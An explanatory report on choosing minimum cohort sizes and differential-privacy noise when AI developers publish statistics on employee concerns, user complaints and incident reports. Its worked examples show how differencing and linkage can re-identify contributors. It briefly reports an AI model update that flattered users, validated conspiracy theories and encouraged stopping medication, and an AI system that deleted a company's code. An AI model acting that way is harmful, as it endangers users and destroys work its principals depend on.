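# Minimum cohort sizes for publishing confidential AI safety and incident statistics

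## What AI developers could publish and whom it could expose

AI developers hold confidential records of what goes wrong with their systems, such as safety concerns from employees, complaints from users and accident reports from businesses that have deployed a model. Regulators, researchers, insurers and employees have reasons to want statistics on these records. But a published total can expose the people behind it, especially when there are few of them. Statistical agencies have dealt with this problem for decades in censuses and business surveys. Their methods, called statistical disclosure control, limit what published figures reveal about any contributor. A contributor is any person or organisation whose report, answer or conversation is counted. The simplest method is to set a minimum cohort size, or threshold, and publish no figure based on fewer distinct contributors than that.

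How well that carries over to AI depends first on what the records contain.

### Four kinds of confidential record

An employee concern is a report that an employee makes inside the company, for example that a team cut a test short to meet a release date. A board or regulator could use yearly counts by subject and outcome to see whether staff report problems and whether managers resolve them. The counts would omit everyone who kept quiet, so a low count could equally mean that the company is careful or that it intimidates its staff. Staff surveys fill part of that gap because they also reach employees who never filed a report. A developer could publish, for example, the share of staff who expect to suffer for raising a concern.

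Users generate conversations and, much less often, complaints. Anthropic already summarises groups of conversations with a system called Anthropic Insights (originally Clio), and researchers can use such summaries to learn what people use a model for and where it falls short. Records of complaints are less complete. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that some model developers had no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms did not always capture what had happened.

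An incident report concerns a particular deployment, such as a hospital's transcription tool or a bank's chatbot. Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have, and one of their examples is an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Counts of such events help developers prevent repeats and insurers price the risk. By November 2025, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, and California is also due to publish annual summaries.

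Wei and Heim sort reporting systems by who has access to the reporter's identity: open, confidential or anonymous. This distinction matters less when statistics are published, because even an anonymous report has a date, a team and a subject, and a colleague could use a table of those details to identify its writer.

### Why count users' reports at all

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues for collecting complaints and adding them up. Its opening example is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users began posting that the new version validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not caught the fault before the update and noticed it because enough people complained about it publicly. It withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and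 colleagues ask what subtler faults go unnoticed because no post about them spreads.

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a standing reporting system for one specific AI product. People affected by the product send in reports, and an administrator pools them over time and acts when certain patterns appear. Pooling matters because many similar bad experiences are more likely than a single one to mean that something is wrong with the product. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outsider such as a government body or an activist non-profit. In one of their speculative examples, a hospital gathers reports on an AI scribe, a tool that writes up medical appointments, and finds that it repeatedly makes errors in visits about pregnancy complications. The hospital can then give its maternity clinicians temporary guidance and tell the vendor. As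 far as Dai and colleagues knew in June 2025, no public system of this kind for AI was in mainstream use. They see summaries of conversations as serving a different purpose, because the summaries draw on all chats rather than the ones that somebody found troubling.

People who report under the proposal would not be a random sample, so a raw count of their reports would give no rate. Officials who run the American vaccine reporting system, one of the models for the proposal, compare reports of a side effect with how often they would expect it anyway. An AI developer would need its own baseline. The finding about the scribe is useful because it is so narrow, but reports that narrow might come from four or five clinicians. The hospital could act on them internally, though a privacy threshold would probably keep the figure from the public.

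### From records to published figures

A record is everything a dataset holds about one contributor, such as an engineer's concern and its date, team and subject. A table counts records, and each figure in it is a cell. In the invented table below, a developer asked three teams whether they would feel safe reporting a concern.

| Team | Yes | No | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 31 | 9 | 40 |
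| Evaluations | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Security | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 36 | 16 | 52 |

The records behind such a table usually contain quasi-identifiers, which are attributes that don't identify anyone on their own but may in combination. At a large developer, many people work in security, many work in the London office and many joined in 2024, but perhaps only one person fits all three descriptions.

Identity disclosure happens when someone links a named person or organisation to a record or a figure. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) gives the example of a table showing one death in a particular town, from which an intruder could identify the deceased. Someone could likewise link the single "no" from the security team to one of its members if that member has already complained in public.

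Attribute disclosure means learning something about a known person or organisation without finding their record. All six evaluators answered "no", so anyone who knows an evaluator knows their answer. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) calls this group attribute disclosure in its chapter *Frequency tables* and describes it as a "much neglected threat". It also describes a variant in which a member of the group learns the others' answers. Here, the one security engineer who said "no" can tell that all five colleagues said "yes". The Dutch statistics office (CBS) traces attribute disclosure to empty cells in its *Statistical Disclosure Control* glossary. In this table, the zero beside the evaluations team reveals its members' answers.

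Suppression means withholding a cell because its count falls below the threshold. With a threshold of five, the developer would blank out the lone "no" from security but still print the six from evaluations, which is the worse disclosure. Readers could also recover the blanked number by subtracting five from the total of six. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives an example from AI usage data. If a group of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the one remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic treats recovering such a number as a harm only when it leads to information about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

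Anyone who tries to identify a contributor from published figures, for example by subtraction, is called an intruder. An intruder could be a manager with the team's staff list.

### A person, a team, a customer

A figure can protect individuals and still expose the organisation they work for. Suppose a developer publishes that it received 60 incident reports about its medical scribe last year, each from a different clinician. No clinician stands out among 60. But if all 60 work for the only hospital group known to use the scribe, readers learn that group's incident count. The cohort is 60 if the developer counts people, but one if it counts customers. A threshold protects only the unit it counts, so a developer has to decide whether it is protecting a person, a small group such as one team, or an organisation and its deployment. The figure for the evaluations team in the table exposes all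 six members without singling out any of them.

Anthropic makes similar distinctions in its threat model, which lists the harms it tries to prevent when it shares data on how people use Claude. It aims to stop anyone from showing that a named person discussed their bankruptcy with Claude, or inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition. The threat model also covers sensitive facts about the members of a recognisable local congregation, and a recognisable company's unannounced product plans, though Anthropic classes the product plans as a matter of commercial confidentiality. Anthropic sets no fixed size for a safe group. Narrowing a finding to twenty real people matters little if the finding is that they like swimming, but much more if it is that they are seeking advice on ending a relationship.

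EU data protection law covers natural persons, not organisations, so the hospital group's incident count falls outside it unless the count also relates to an individual. Official statisticians in the UK follow a wider rule. According to the UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys*, the 2007 statistics act defines personal information as data that could reveal the identity of a person or an organisation. An AI developer is not a statistics office, so its customers would have to rely mostly on their contracts for that kind of protection.

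### When a figure counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to a published figure about people if the figure is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out how to decide this in its July 2026 draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, so an intruder does not need a name. Data can be anonymous even if the chance of identification is not zero, but that chance must be insignificant in reality, given the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

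The Board proposes three tests. Data pass No Record Isolation if they contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single individual. A list of employee concerns by team, office and month would fail if any row were unique. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* summarises No Linkage as meaning that nobody can link the data to another dataset about the same person. The Board thinks that opinion survey answers without demographic details may pass this test. If the answers included job level and office, someone could link them to the developer's staff directory.

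No Inference is the test most likely to cause problems for a publisher of tables. Data fail it if they support a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data, and cannot be drawn from general knowledge or facts about the population at large. To check for reliance, the Board suggests comparing A(D) with A(D′), where D is the original dataset, D′ is the same dataset without one person's data, and A is the process that turns a dataset into a publication. If a reader can draw the conclusion equally well from both, it comes from knowledge of people in general. If only A(D) supports it, the publication reveals something about that person.

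Two of the Board's examples would apply to an AI developer almost unchanged. In one, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. Internal reports show that it employs six engineers and that five of them form a product team costing €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000. Statisticians call subtracting one figure from another to isolate a small group "differencing". In the other example, team members rate the company's culture from 1 to 5 and their line manager sees only the totals. If everybody took part and nobody chose more than 3, the manager knows that every member is critical.

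Data that pass all three tests count as anonymous. Data that fail any of them need further analysis, which can consider who is able to exploit the weakness. In the salary example, only readers with access to the internal reports can do the subtraction, so the published total could be anonymous for the public but personal data for colleagues.

The text is not final. The EDPB adopted it as version 1.0 for public consultation and took comments until 30 October 2026. The final version may take much longer, since the EDPB finalised its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which explain when an organisation's "legitimate interests" allow it to use personal data, 25 months after the consultation draft.

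The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tests whether data is anonymous by asking whether a "motivated intruder" would succeed in identifying someone. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, which the law firm Taylor Wessing dates to March 2025, describes the intruder as a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone. The intruder has access to the internet, libraries and public documents, may use AI chatbots, and will question people who know more. An educated guess does not count as identification, even if it is correct, because the intruder must have a degree of certainty. The guidance may change, because the ICO has had it under review since a new data law took effect in June 2025.

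In one of the ICO's examples, a researcher asks a public authority every year for statistics on the participants in a programme. The authority releases them three times but refuses the fourth request, because the programme now has fewer participants, a high-profile event has given people a reason to try to identify them, and media reports have made more information available. An AI developer that publishes yearly figures on employees' safety concerns could face the same problem after one public resignation.

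The ICO asks who would want to identify someone and why, while the EDPB cautions against treating "lack of motivation" as a safeguard, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. Both agree that colleagues may be the ones who identify someone. The ICO gives the example of an employee who recognises a co-worker on long-term sick leave in an absence statistic.

Anthropic combines the EDPB's three tests with the ICO's intruder test. It assumes the intruder is an outsider who has the most capable AI models available but only published material and other information the public could obtain. Assuming an outsider seems reasonable for conversations sampled from a very large number of users, but it would be wrong for employee concerns, because a manager who remembers the meeting described in a complaint is best placed to recognise it. Banning the manager by contract from trying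 to guess who complained would not be enough under the EDPB's draft, which allows contractual bans only as a complement to technical measures.

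## What a minimum cohort size guarantees

A minimum cohort size is meant to hide each contributor within a group. If ten people contributed to a figure, a reader shouldn't be able to tell which of them said what. In the late 1990s, computer scientists formalized a version of this idea as k-anonymity, which guarantees less than one might expect. A threshold on published counts provides a different guarantee from k-anonymity.

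### Hiding one record among several

*Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (Samarati and Sweeney, 1998) proposes a way for hospitals and other organisations to share individual records without revealing whose they are. Deleting the names is not enough, because a reader can match the remaining details to a list that includes names. In one city's voter list, which cost twenty dollars, 69% of the 54,805 voters had a unique combination of birth date and five-digit postcode. The proposed remedy is to make such details, called quasi-identifiers, less precise until every record shares its values with several others. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) defines a table as k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs at least k times.

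The quasi-identifiers in the invented records below are job title and office. The developer withholds the first two columns and publishes the other three.

| Job title | Office | Published job | Published region | Concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test engineer | London | Technical | Europe | Shortened test |
| Data engineer | Dublin | Technical | Europe | Retaliation |
| Security engineer | Zurich | Technical | Europe | Access to model weights |
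| Recruiter | San Francisco | Non-technical | US | Harassment |
| Lawyer | New York | Non-technical | US | Shortened test |
| Policy analyst | Washington | Non-technical | US | Data leak |

Each of the six original records has a unique combination of title and office. The published columns contain only two combinations, each shared by three records, so they are 3-anonymous. The concerns are unchanged because they are what readers want to know about.

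Samarati and Sweeney call this blurring generalisation. They also delete a few unusual records that would otherwise force the publisher to make everyone else's details vaguer. They tried the method on the records of 265 patients, all unique beforehand. In one sample of the output, their program cut postcodes to three digits and birth dates to the year, and dropped a patient with an unusual postcode.

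### What "1 in k" assumes

*t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) states the resulting guarantee that someone who knows only a person's quasi-identifier values cannot pick out that person's record with confidence greater than 1/k. A manager who knows that the London test engineer filed one of the concerns above has a one in three chance of choosing the right row.

The guarantee can fail when a reader knows something more about a person. If the manager remembers that the test engineer argued about a shortened test, the manager can tell that the first row is hers. The guarantee also requires that each person have only one record and that the publisher blur every attribute a reader could look up elsewhere. Samarati and Sweeney concede that no publisher can foresee all of these attributes, because there are too many semi-public sources, such as occupational lists and survey responses.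 Sweeney states that k-anonymity protects against linking to known outside sources and that other kinds of inference may still identify people.

A threshold on a published count differs from k-anonymity because it applies to totals rather than rows. If the developer counted the published rows by job and region, both counts would be three and would meet a threshold of three. If it also split them by subject, every count would be one and would fail. Conversely, a developer can publish a large total from records that are all unique, provided it never releases the records.

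The 1 in k figure doesn't carry over to counts either. Suppose a developer publishes that 12 members of a team filed concerns. If the team has 400 members, a manager who picks one at random has a 3% chance of finding a complainant. If it has 13 members, the chance is 92%. For the same count of 12, the complainants' protection depends on how many colleagues didn't complain.

### When everyone gives the same answer

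If all 12 members of a team report pressure to skip a test, the published figure passes a threshold of ten but still reveals how every member answered. This is group attribute disclosure, as with the six evaluators in the earlier table, and k-anonymity has the same weakness.

*ℓ-Diversity* estimates how often everyone in a group would share the same answer by chance. Its example has 60,000 records in groups of five, with three equally likely answers unrelated to the quasi-identifiers. The chance that all five members of a group agree is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81, so about 148 of the 12,000 groups would be unanimous, exposing the answers of about 740 people.

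Larger groups help a lot when answers are evenly spread, where the chance that a group of ten is unanimous falls to 1 in 19,683. They help much less when most people agree. If 90% of staff would give the same answer, a team of ten is unanimous 35% of the time and a team of 20 is unanimous 12% of the time. These figures assume that colleagues answer independently, but a manager who presses one engineer to skip a test has probably pressed the rest of the team, so real teams are probably unanimous more often.

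Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a further condition, ℓ-diversity, which requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. The loosest reading requires only ℓ different answers, so the team of 12 would satisfy ℓ = 2 with a single dissenter, and readers could still be 92% sure of each member's answer. A stricter version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread. It requires −Σ p log p to be at least log ℓ, where p is the share of the group giving each answer. On a yes-or-no question, a team that splits 6 to 6 reaches exactly ℓ = 2, and one that splits 9 to 3 reaches only about 1.75. A developer that required ℓ = 2 could therefore publish yes-or-no results only for teams that split exactly in half.

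A third version caps the count of the most common answer at a chosen multiple of the rest, but it can be impossible to satisfy. If 90% of all patients in a dataset have heart problems, at least one group will have a rate of 90% or more, however the publisher divides the patients.

Li and colleagues found other weaknesses. In their example, 1% of 10,000 people test positive for a virus. A group with 49 positives and one negative is as diverse as a group with one positive and 49 negatives, but members of the first group appear 98% likely to be infected. Different answers can also have similar meanings. A group whose concerns were "skipped test", "shortened test" and "ignored test result" would have three distinct values, but readers would still learn that everyone in it had complained about testing.

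Their alternative, t-closeness, requires the distribution of answers in each group to be within a distance t of the distribution in the whole table. For a yes-or-no question, this distance is the difference between the percentage of people who answered yes in the group and the percentage overall. If 40% of all staff report pressure to skip tests and t is 0.2, the developer may publish a team's result only if it lies between 20% and 60%. The team in which all 12 members reported pressure would be 0.6 away from the average, so the developer would have to withhold its result or merge the team with others.

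That protects the team, but it also removes the result that a board or regulator would most want to see. Li and colleagues accept this loss because they think a publisher has to limit clear links between group and answer. They also admit that their distance measure is imperfect, since it treats a rise from 1% to 11% the same as a rise from 40% to 50%, even though the first is an elevenfold increase.

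### Working out a withheld number

The next invented table counts employees by team and by the subject of their concern, with one concern per employee.

| Team | Testing | Security | Conduct | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| Deployment | 7 | 12 | 10 | 29 |
| Research | 11 | 6 | 14 | 31 |
| All | 27 | 26 | 27 | 80 |

With a threshold of five, the developer withholds the 3 in the first row, but readers can recover it by subtracting 9 and 8 from the row's total of 20.

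Statisticians block this subtraction by withholding further cells, which they call complementary suppression. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, withholds at least one more value when subtraction could reveal a hidden one. In a table with totals in both directions, hiding one more cell is not enough. If the developer also hides the 9 beside the 3, readers can still find the 3 by subtracting 10 and 14 from the "Conduct" column's total of 27. If it hides the 10 in that column as well, they can recover the 9 from the "Testing" column and then the 3 from the row. The developer has to hide a fourth cell, the 7, to complete a rectangle. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* has a similar example in which protecting one cell requires hiding three others.

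Readers of the protected table can work out only that the hidden 3 lies between 0 and 12. To achieve that, the developer withheld cells covering 29 of the 80 employees. Any other rectangle of cells that includes the 3 would have hidden more employees, between 31 and 37.

Merging cells is an alternative. The NSW Department of Education's *Data suppression standard* combines a small cell with the next smallest when subtraction would reveal the small cell's value. Here, the developer could merge "Security" and "Conduct" for all three teams. Every figure would then be at least 7, but readers would no longer see separate figures for the two subjects.

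None of this stops a reader from working out a withheld number by comparing two tables. Ritchie (2021), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, gives an invented example in which one table lists 42 residents aged 65 or over and another splits the same residents by education. The second table shows 39 without a degree, omits the number with a degree because it is below five, and gives the total as 39 so that the missing number can't be found by subtraction within that table. A reader with both tables can subtract 39 from 42 and learn that three residents have a degree.

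Percentages can have the same effect. Another of Ritchie's tables reports that 92% of 12 rural residents are white, which means that exactly one is not. A threshold applied to the 12 would not prevent this. Ritchie suggests always showing the smaller share when there are only two possible answers, so that anyone checking the table notices the problem.

### Before and after one person joins

Subtraction also works across time. Suppose a developer runs a standing survey and shows results for any team with at least ten answers. In March the results for the evaluations team show 11 answers, four of them reporting pressure to skip tests. In April one engineer joins the team and fills in the survey, and the results show 12 answers, five reporting pressure. If nobody else changed their answer, the new engineer reported pressure.

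A higher threshold would not have helped, because the same subtraction works with 1,000 answers and 1,001. The developer's two published pages are in effect the A(D) and A(D′) of the EDPB's test, one with a person's data and one without.

Sweeney describes a version of this for k-anonymous records. A hospital publishes a table, adds two patients and then publishes a new table that blurs the records differently. Each table is 2-anonymous, but a reader who links them can find unique records of patients who were in both. Sweeney's solution is to keep the old rows as they first appeared and add the new ones. The equivalent for a survey would be to leave the March figure unchanged and report newcomers separately once there are ten, which could take years in a small team.

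No publisher can rule out differencing. Ritchie points out that for any table, there is a second table that would isolate single people when subtracted from the first. A publisher could prove that a table is safe only by knowing every other table that anyone has produced or will produce from the same data. Statistics offices reduce the risk by planning most of their tables in advance, so that each one limits what the later ones can show. A developer that answers questions from journalists, regulators and its own board as they arrive is less able to limit this risk, especially if different departments answer them.

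### Separate releases about the same people

The second release may also come from an organisation that the first publisher has never dealt with. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of two hospitals in the same city, one publishing 4-anonymous records and the other 6-anonymous records. Alice's employer knows her age and postcode and knows that she visited both hospitals. Alice matches four records in the first table and six in the second, but AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups, so her employer can infer that she has it.

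To measure how often this works, Ganta and colleagues took two census datasets and treated occupation as the secret. From each, they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, made each sample k-anonymous separately, and looked for occupations that appeared in both of a person's groups. With k at 5, the attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one dataset and narrowed it to four or fewer possibilities for more than 60%. In the other dataset, those figures were about 60% and about 95%.

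The second dataset did worse even though its groups averaged close to 40 people under the anonymising method that Ganta and colleagues used most. It had 247 occupation categories, compared with 14 in the first, and two groups are less likely to share a value by chance when there are many possible values. A developer that sorts concerns under five broad headings would therefore be less exposed than one that uses 200 detailed headings.

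Raising k reduced the number of people exposed. Adding ℓ-diversity or t-closeness also seemed to help, but many people remained vulnerable and the groups became much larger. In the second dataset, with k at 10, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 under ℓ-diversity and about 1,300 under t-closeness.

The experiment assumed an intruder who knows that a person is in both datasets and can find that person's group in each. K-anonymity's designers never meant it for independent releases, so Ganta and colleagues don't describe their results as a flaw in it. But AI developers may well face such releases. An engineer might raise a concern internally and also take it to a whistleblowing charity. The developer's table might list concerns about testing, security and conduct from the London office, while the charity's lists concerns about testing and pay from AI staff in London. A manager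 who knows that the engineer went to both can then work out that the concern was about testing. Ganta and colleagues show that differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much one person's data can change a publication, keeps a guarantee when releases are combined.

### Counting reports instead of people

These examples all assume that each person counts once. A developer can break that assumption without noticing if it applies its threshold to the number of reports instead of the number of people who filed them. Suppose it publishes that the security team filed 12 concerns about access to model weights last year and that managers rejected all of them. If one engineer filed all 12, the figure passes a threshold of ten even though it describes how managers treated one person. Colleagues will probably recognise that person as the one who kept complaining.

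The developer can avoid this by counting distinct people, but only if it can tell them apart. With a fully anonymous reporting channel, it can't know whether 12 reports came from 12 people or from one. It could give each reporter a reusable code, though linking a person's reports also gives an investigator more information for identifying them.

Even when a minimum cohort size counts people, one person can account for most of a total. If 12 people filed 60 reports and one of them filed 49, the total mostly reflects that person. For this reason, statistical agencies also use dominance rules to withhold totals when one or two contributors account for most of the amount.

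### Choosing k

A threshold reliably prevents a single figure from directly identifying one contributor. Ritchie argues that three is the only value with an objective statistical basis. A cell of one can identify its contributor. In a cell of two, each contributor can subtract their own data and learn the other's. In a cell of three, nobody can do this alone, although two contributors could pool their data to learn the third's. By the same logic, nine contributors in a cell of ten would have to pool their data to expose the tenth, so higher thresholds do give more protection against insiders.

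The usual argument for a threshold above three is that it protects against differencing, which Ritchie tested with simulated data. Each simulation tabulated a whole population and a subset of it, applied a threshold to both tables, and subtracted one from the other. With 500 records, the subtraction exposed at least one count of one or two in 95% of runs at a threshold of three, 67% at ten, and 48% at 30. Raising the threshold also withheld more data. A threshold of three withheld at least one cell in 51% of runs, and a threshold of ten did so in 96%. With 5,000 records, raising the threshold from three to ten barely changed how often ones and twos were exposed.

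Higher thresholds could even increase the share of cells below the threshold that readers could recover. In a real dataset of 686 charity records, comparing row totals recovered none of these cells at thresholds from three to six, 80% at ten and all of them at 13. A higher threshold withholds more cells, so there are more for a reader to recover. None of the recovered cells was a one or a two, so their recovery matters only if the publisher thinks a seven or an eight also needs protection. Ritchie found no value at which risk dropped sharply and no evidence that ten was better or worse than any other number.

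A threshold of ten became popular largely by imitation. In 2003 a research laboratory at the UK's Office for National Statistics raised its threshold from three to ten. Its staff had simulations, since lost, suggesting that the risk was negligible above five. One researcher was already using ten, and a straw poll found that others would accept it. By 2021, secure research facilities in the UK public sector were using thresholds from three to 30.

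Mathematics alone can't determine the right minimum cohort size, because the risk depends on facts outside the formula, such as how far colleagues agree, what else is public and how many people could have contributed. Samarati and Sweeney left open the question of how large k should be. The Government Analysis Function also considers the intruder's motivation, since someone with a strong personal or political interest in a table may spend more time trying to identify a person in it. A developer might reasonably choose a minimum of five for a question about office equipment and 20 for one about retaliation. If its teams have eight members each, a threshold of 20 would rule out any team-level figure on retaliation.

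## Random noise as an alternative to withholding counts

A developer can add a random number to every count and publish them all, instead of withholding the small ones. Subtracting one published count from another then no longer reliably reveals a person's answer. In the survey of the evaluations team, reports of pressure rose from four to five when one engineer joined, which revealed that engineer's answer. With noise in both months' figures, readers might have seen five and then three, and could not have told how the engineer answered.

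The noise has to be large enough to hide one person and small enough to leave the figure useful. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) showed how to set the amount. Researchers now call this approach differential privacy.

### The definition

Differential privacy compares what a publisher could release from two datasets, x and x′, that differ in one row. Let M be the process that turns a dataset into a publication, including the random noise. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible results E,

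Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E]

One row can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε (epsilon) means more protection. The limit is a factor of about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 1.1 when ε is 0.1. The EDPB's comparison of A(D) with A(D′) is similar, but it sets no numerical limit on how far the two may differ.

The noise also limits what an intruder can conclude. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that an engineer filed a concern. After seeing a count published at an epsilon of 1, the manager can justifiably be at most 73% sure. At an epsilon of 0.1, the limit is 52%. These limits hold even if the manager knows every other record.

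The definition is strict because it covers every possible result. Suppose a developer with 1,000 complaints picks one at random and publishes it in full, with the complainant's name. Each complainant faces a risk of only 1 in 1,000, but the developer always exposes someone. Dwork and colleagues use a similar example to reject definitions based only on average differences. Their definition forbids the practice because a result containing someone's complaint has zero probability without that person's record, so its probability with the record can be at most e^ε times zero, which is zero.

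Readers can still draw conclusions about people in general. If a database shows that smoking is associated with heart disease, Dwork and colleagues don't count it as a breach when someone guesses that a particular smoker is at risk. The same reasoning applies to group attribute disclosure. If all 12 members of a team report pressure, a noisy figure of 11 or 13 still suggests that nearly all of them did. Readers could have drawn much the same conclusion without any one member's answer, so differential privacy permits it.

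### How much noise a figure needs

The amount of noise depends on the figure's sensitivity, which is the most the figure can change when one row changes. For a count of people, the sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds noise centred on zero, with the probability of a value y proportional to e^(−ε|y|/S), where S is the sensitivity.

Suppose the true count is 4 with the engineer's record and 3 without it. A published figure of 6 is two steps from 4 and three steps from 3, so it is e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. Any figure's distances from 3 and 4 differ by at most one step, so the ratio of the two likelihoods never exceeds e^ε in either direction, as the definition requires.

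The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt/S). For a count, 95% of the noise therefore lies within about 3/ε.

| Epsilon | 95% of noise lies within | A count of 4 appears as | A count of 4,000 appears as | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 3 to 5 | 3,999 to 4,001 | 95% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 to 7 | 3,997 to 4,003 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 30 | −26 to 34 | 3,970 to 4,030 | 52% |

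The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so at an epsilon of 0.1, a count of 4,000 is still accurate to within 1%, but readers learn almost nothing from a count of 4. The developer can round the results and replace negative numbers with zero, because further calculation on a noisy figure doesn't weaken the guarantee. Splitting a count by subject at most doubles the noise in each cell, however many subjects there are, since a person who changes subject leaves one cell and joins another. But the cells are smaller than the total, so the noise matters more.

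Sums of money need much more noise. If one incident could cost up to $1 million, a developer that publishes total losses at an epsilon of 1 needs noise of about $3 million in either direction.

Noise distorts an average less when the group is large. On a survey question with answers from 1 to 5, one person can move the average of 40 answers by at most 0.1, so at an epsilon of 1 the noise lies within about 0.3. For a team of eight, it would lie within about 1.5, which is too much for most purposes.

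### Rare, serious incidents

Suppose a developer counts incidents in which its medical product contributed to a death. Readers mostly want to know whether there were any. At an epsilon of 1, with rounding to the nearest whole number, a true count of zero becomes one or more about 30% of the time, and a true count of one becomes zero or less equally often. If the developer published counts for ten categories of severe incident in a year with none, about three would show at least one incident.

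Better-designed noise can't solve this. To be right 95% of the time whether or not there was an incident, a method would have to indicate an incident with probability 0.95 when there was one and 0.05 when there was none. The first probability is 19 times the second, so the definition requires an epsilon of at least 2.9. The manager who began 50% sure could then become 95% sure. Readers want to know whether there was one incident or none, but the method has to hide that difference if a single report could account for it.

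A threshold of five also hides the difference, because readers see only "fewer than five", but it doesn't produce incidents that never happened. For the most serious events, I expect a description of the case, published with the agreement of those affected or under a legal duty, to be more useful than either kind of count. Noise works well when one failure produces many reports. If 300 users complain about the same faulty update, an error of three makes no practical difference.

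### Protecting a report, a person or a customer

Differential privacy protects one row at a time, so the guarantee depends on what a row contains. If each row is a report, an epsilon of 1 protects each report. An employee who filed 12 reports gets much weaker protection, because epsilon is multiplied by the number of rows removed. Removing all 12 can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^12, or about 160,000. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists this rule, called group privacy, among the method's basic properties.

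To protect each person rather than each report, a developer can count each person once or cap the number of reports it counts per person. With a cap of three, the noise triples to about 9 in either direction, and the count leaves out any reports beyond a person's third. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) includes tests of such caps on Amazon data from 5,000 users, at an epsilon of 1.

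Protecting a whole deployment requires far more noise. Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 clinicians using an AI scribe, and each can file one report. To hide the group's presence at an epsilon of 1, the developer needs noise of about 3,000 in either direction, so a true total of 4,000 reports could appear as anything from 1,000 to 7,000. The developer could instead count the customers that reported at least one incident. One customer changes that count by at most 1, so noise of about 3 is enough, but readers no longer learn how many incidents there were.

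Published descriptions of the same system sometimes differ on the unit that differential privacy protects. Google applies differential privacy to its Recorder app, where a language model sorts transcripts of recordings into topics and the system adds noise to the topic counts. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the guarantee as "user-level" with an epsilon of 1. The technical paper on the system, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), defines the protected unit as a single upload from a device. The two descriptions match only if each user contributes one upload.

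### Epsilon over several reports

If a developer published the same count every quarter with fresh noise, readers could remove much of the noise by averaging the figures. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the epsilons of the separate releases, which Dwork and colleagues compare to spending a "privacy budget".

A quarterly staff survey with an epsilon of 1 therefore reaches a total epsilon of 4 over a year for anyone who answers every time. At that total, a manager's 50% suspicion could rise to 98%. To keep the year's total at 1, the developer has to use an epsilon of 0.25 each quarter, which increases the noise from about 3 to 12. To keep the total at 1 over five years, the developer has to use 0.05 each quarter, which increases the noise to 60, more than the headcount of most teams.

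Epsilons add only across releases that include the same person. An employee who files one concern appears only in that quarter's count of new concerns, so that person's total epsilon stays at 1. Someone who files a concern every quarter reaches a total of 4 after a year.

Epsilons also add up across organisations. If a developer and a whistleblowing charity each publish figures at an epsilon of 1, an engineer who went to both has a total epsilon of 2, even if neither organisation knows about the other's release. Someone has to track that total, but organisations that don't communicate won't. Within a single system, software can do it. Cheu and colleagues, for example, cap the number of published results to which each upload can contribute.

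### Urania

Counting is simple once somebody has sorted the records into categories. Conversations with a chatbot are harder, because a summary can repeat a private detail without containing any numbers. Google researchers built Urania to summarise conversations with differential privacy throughout. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe four steps:

1. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, and a second model converts the summary into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations have similar lists.
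2. A clustering algorithm with added noise finds the centres of groups of similar conversations. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
3. The system adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that fall below a threshold. In the remaining groups, a language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most common.
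4. A language model writes a title and description for each group using only those keywords.

The last step uses no additional privacy budget, because the model is not given the conversations. The total epsilon is the sum of the amounts for clustering, group sizes and keyword counts, plus any amount used to build the keyword list. The amounts for keyword counts in different groups are not added together, because each conversation belongs to only one group.

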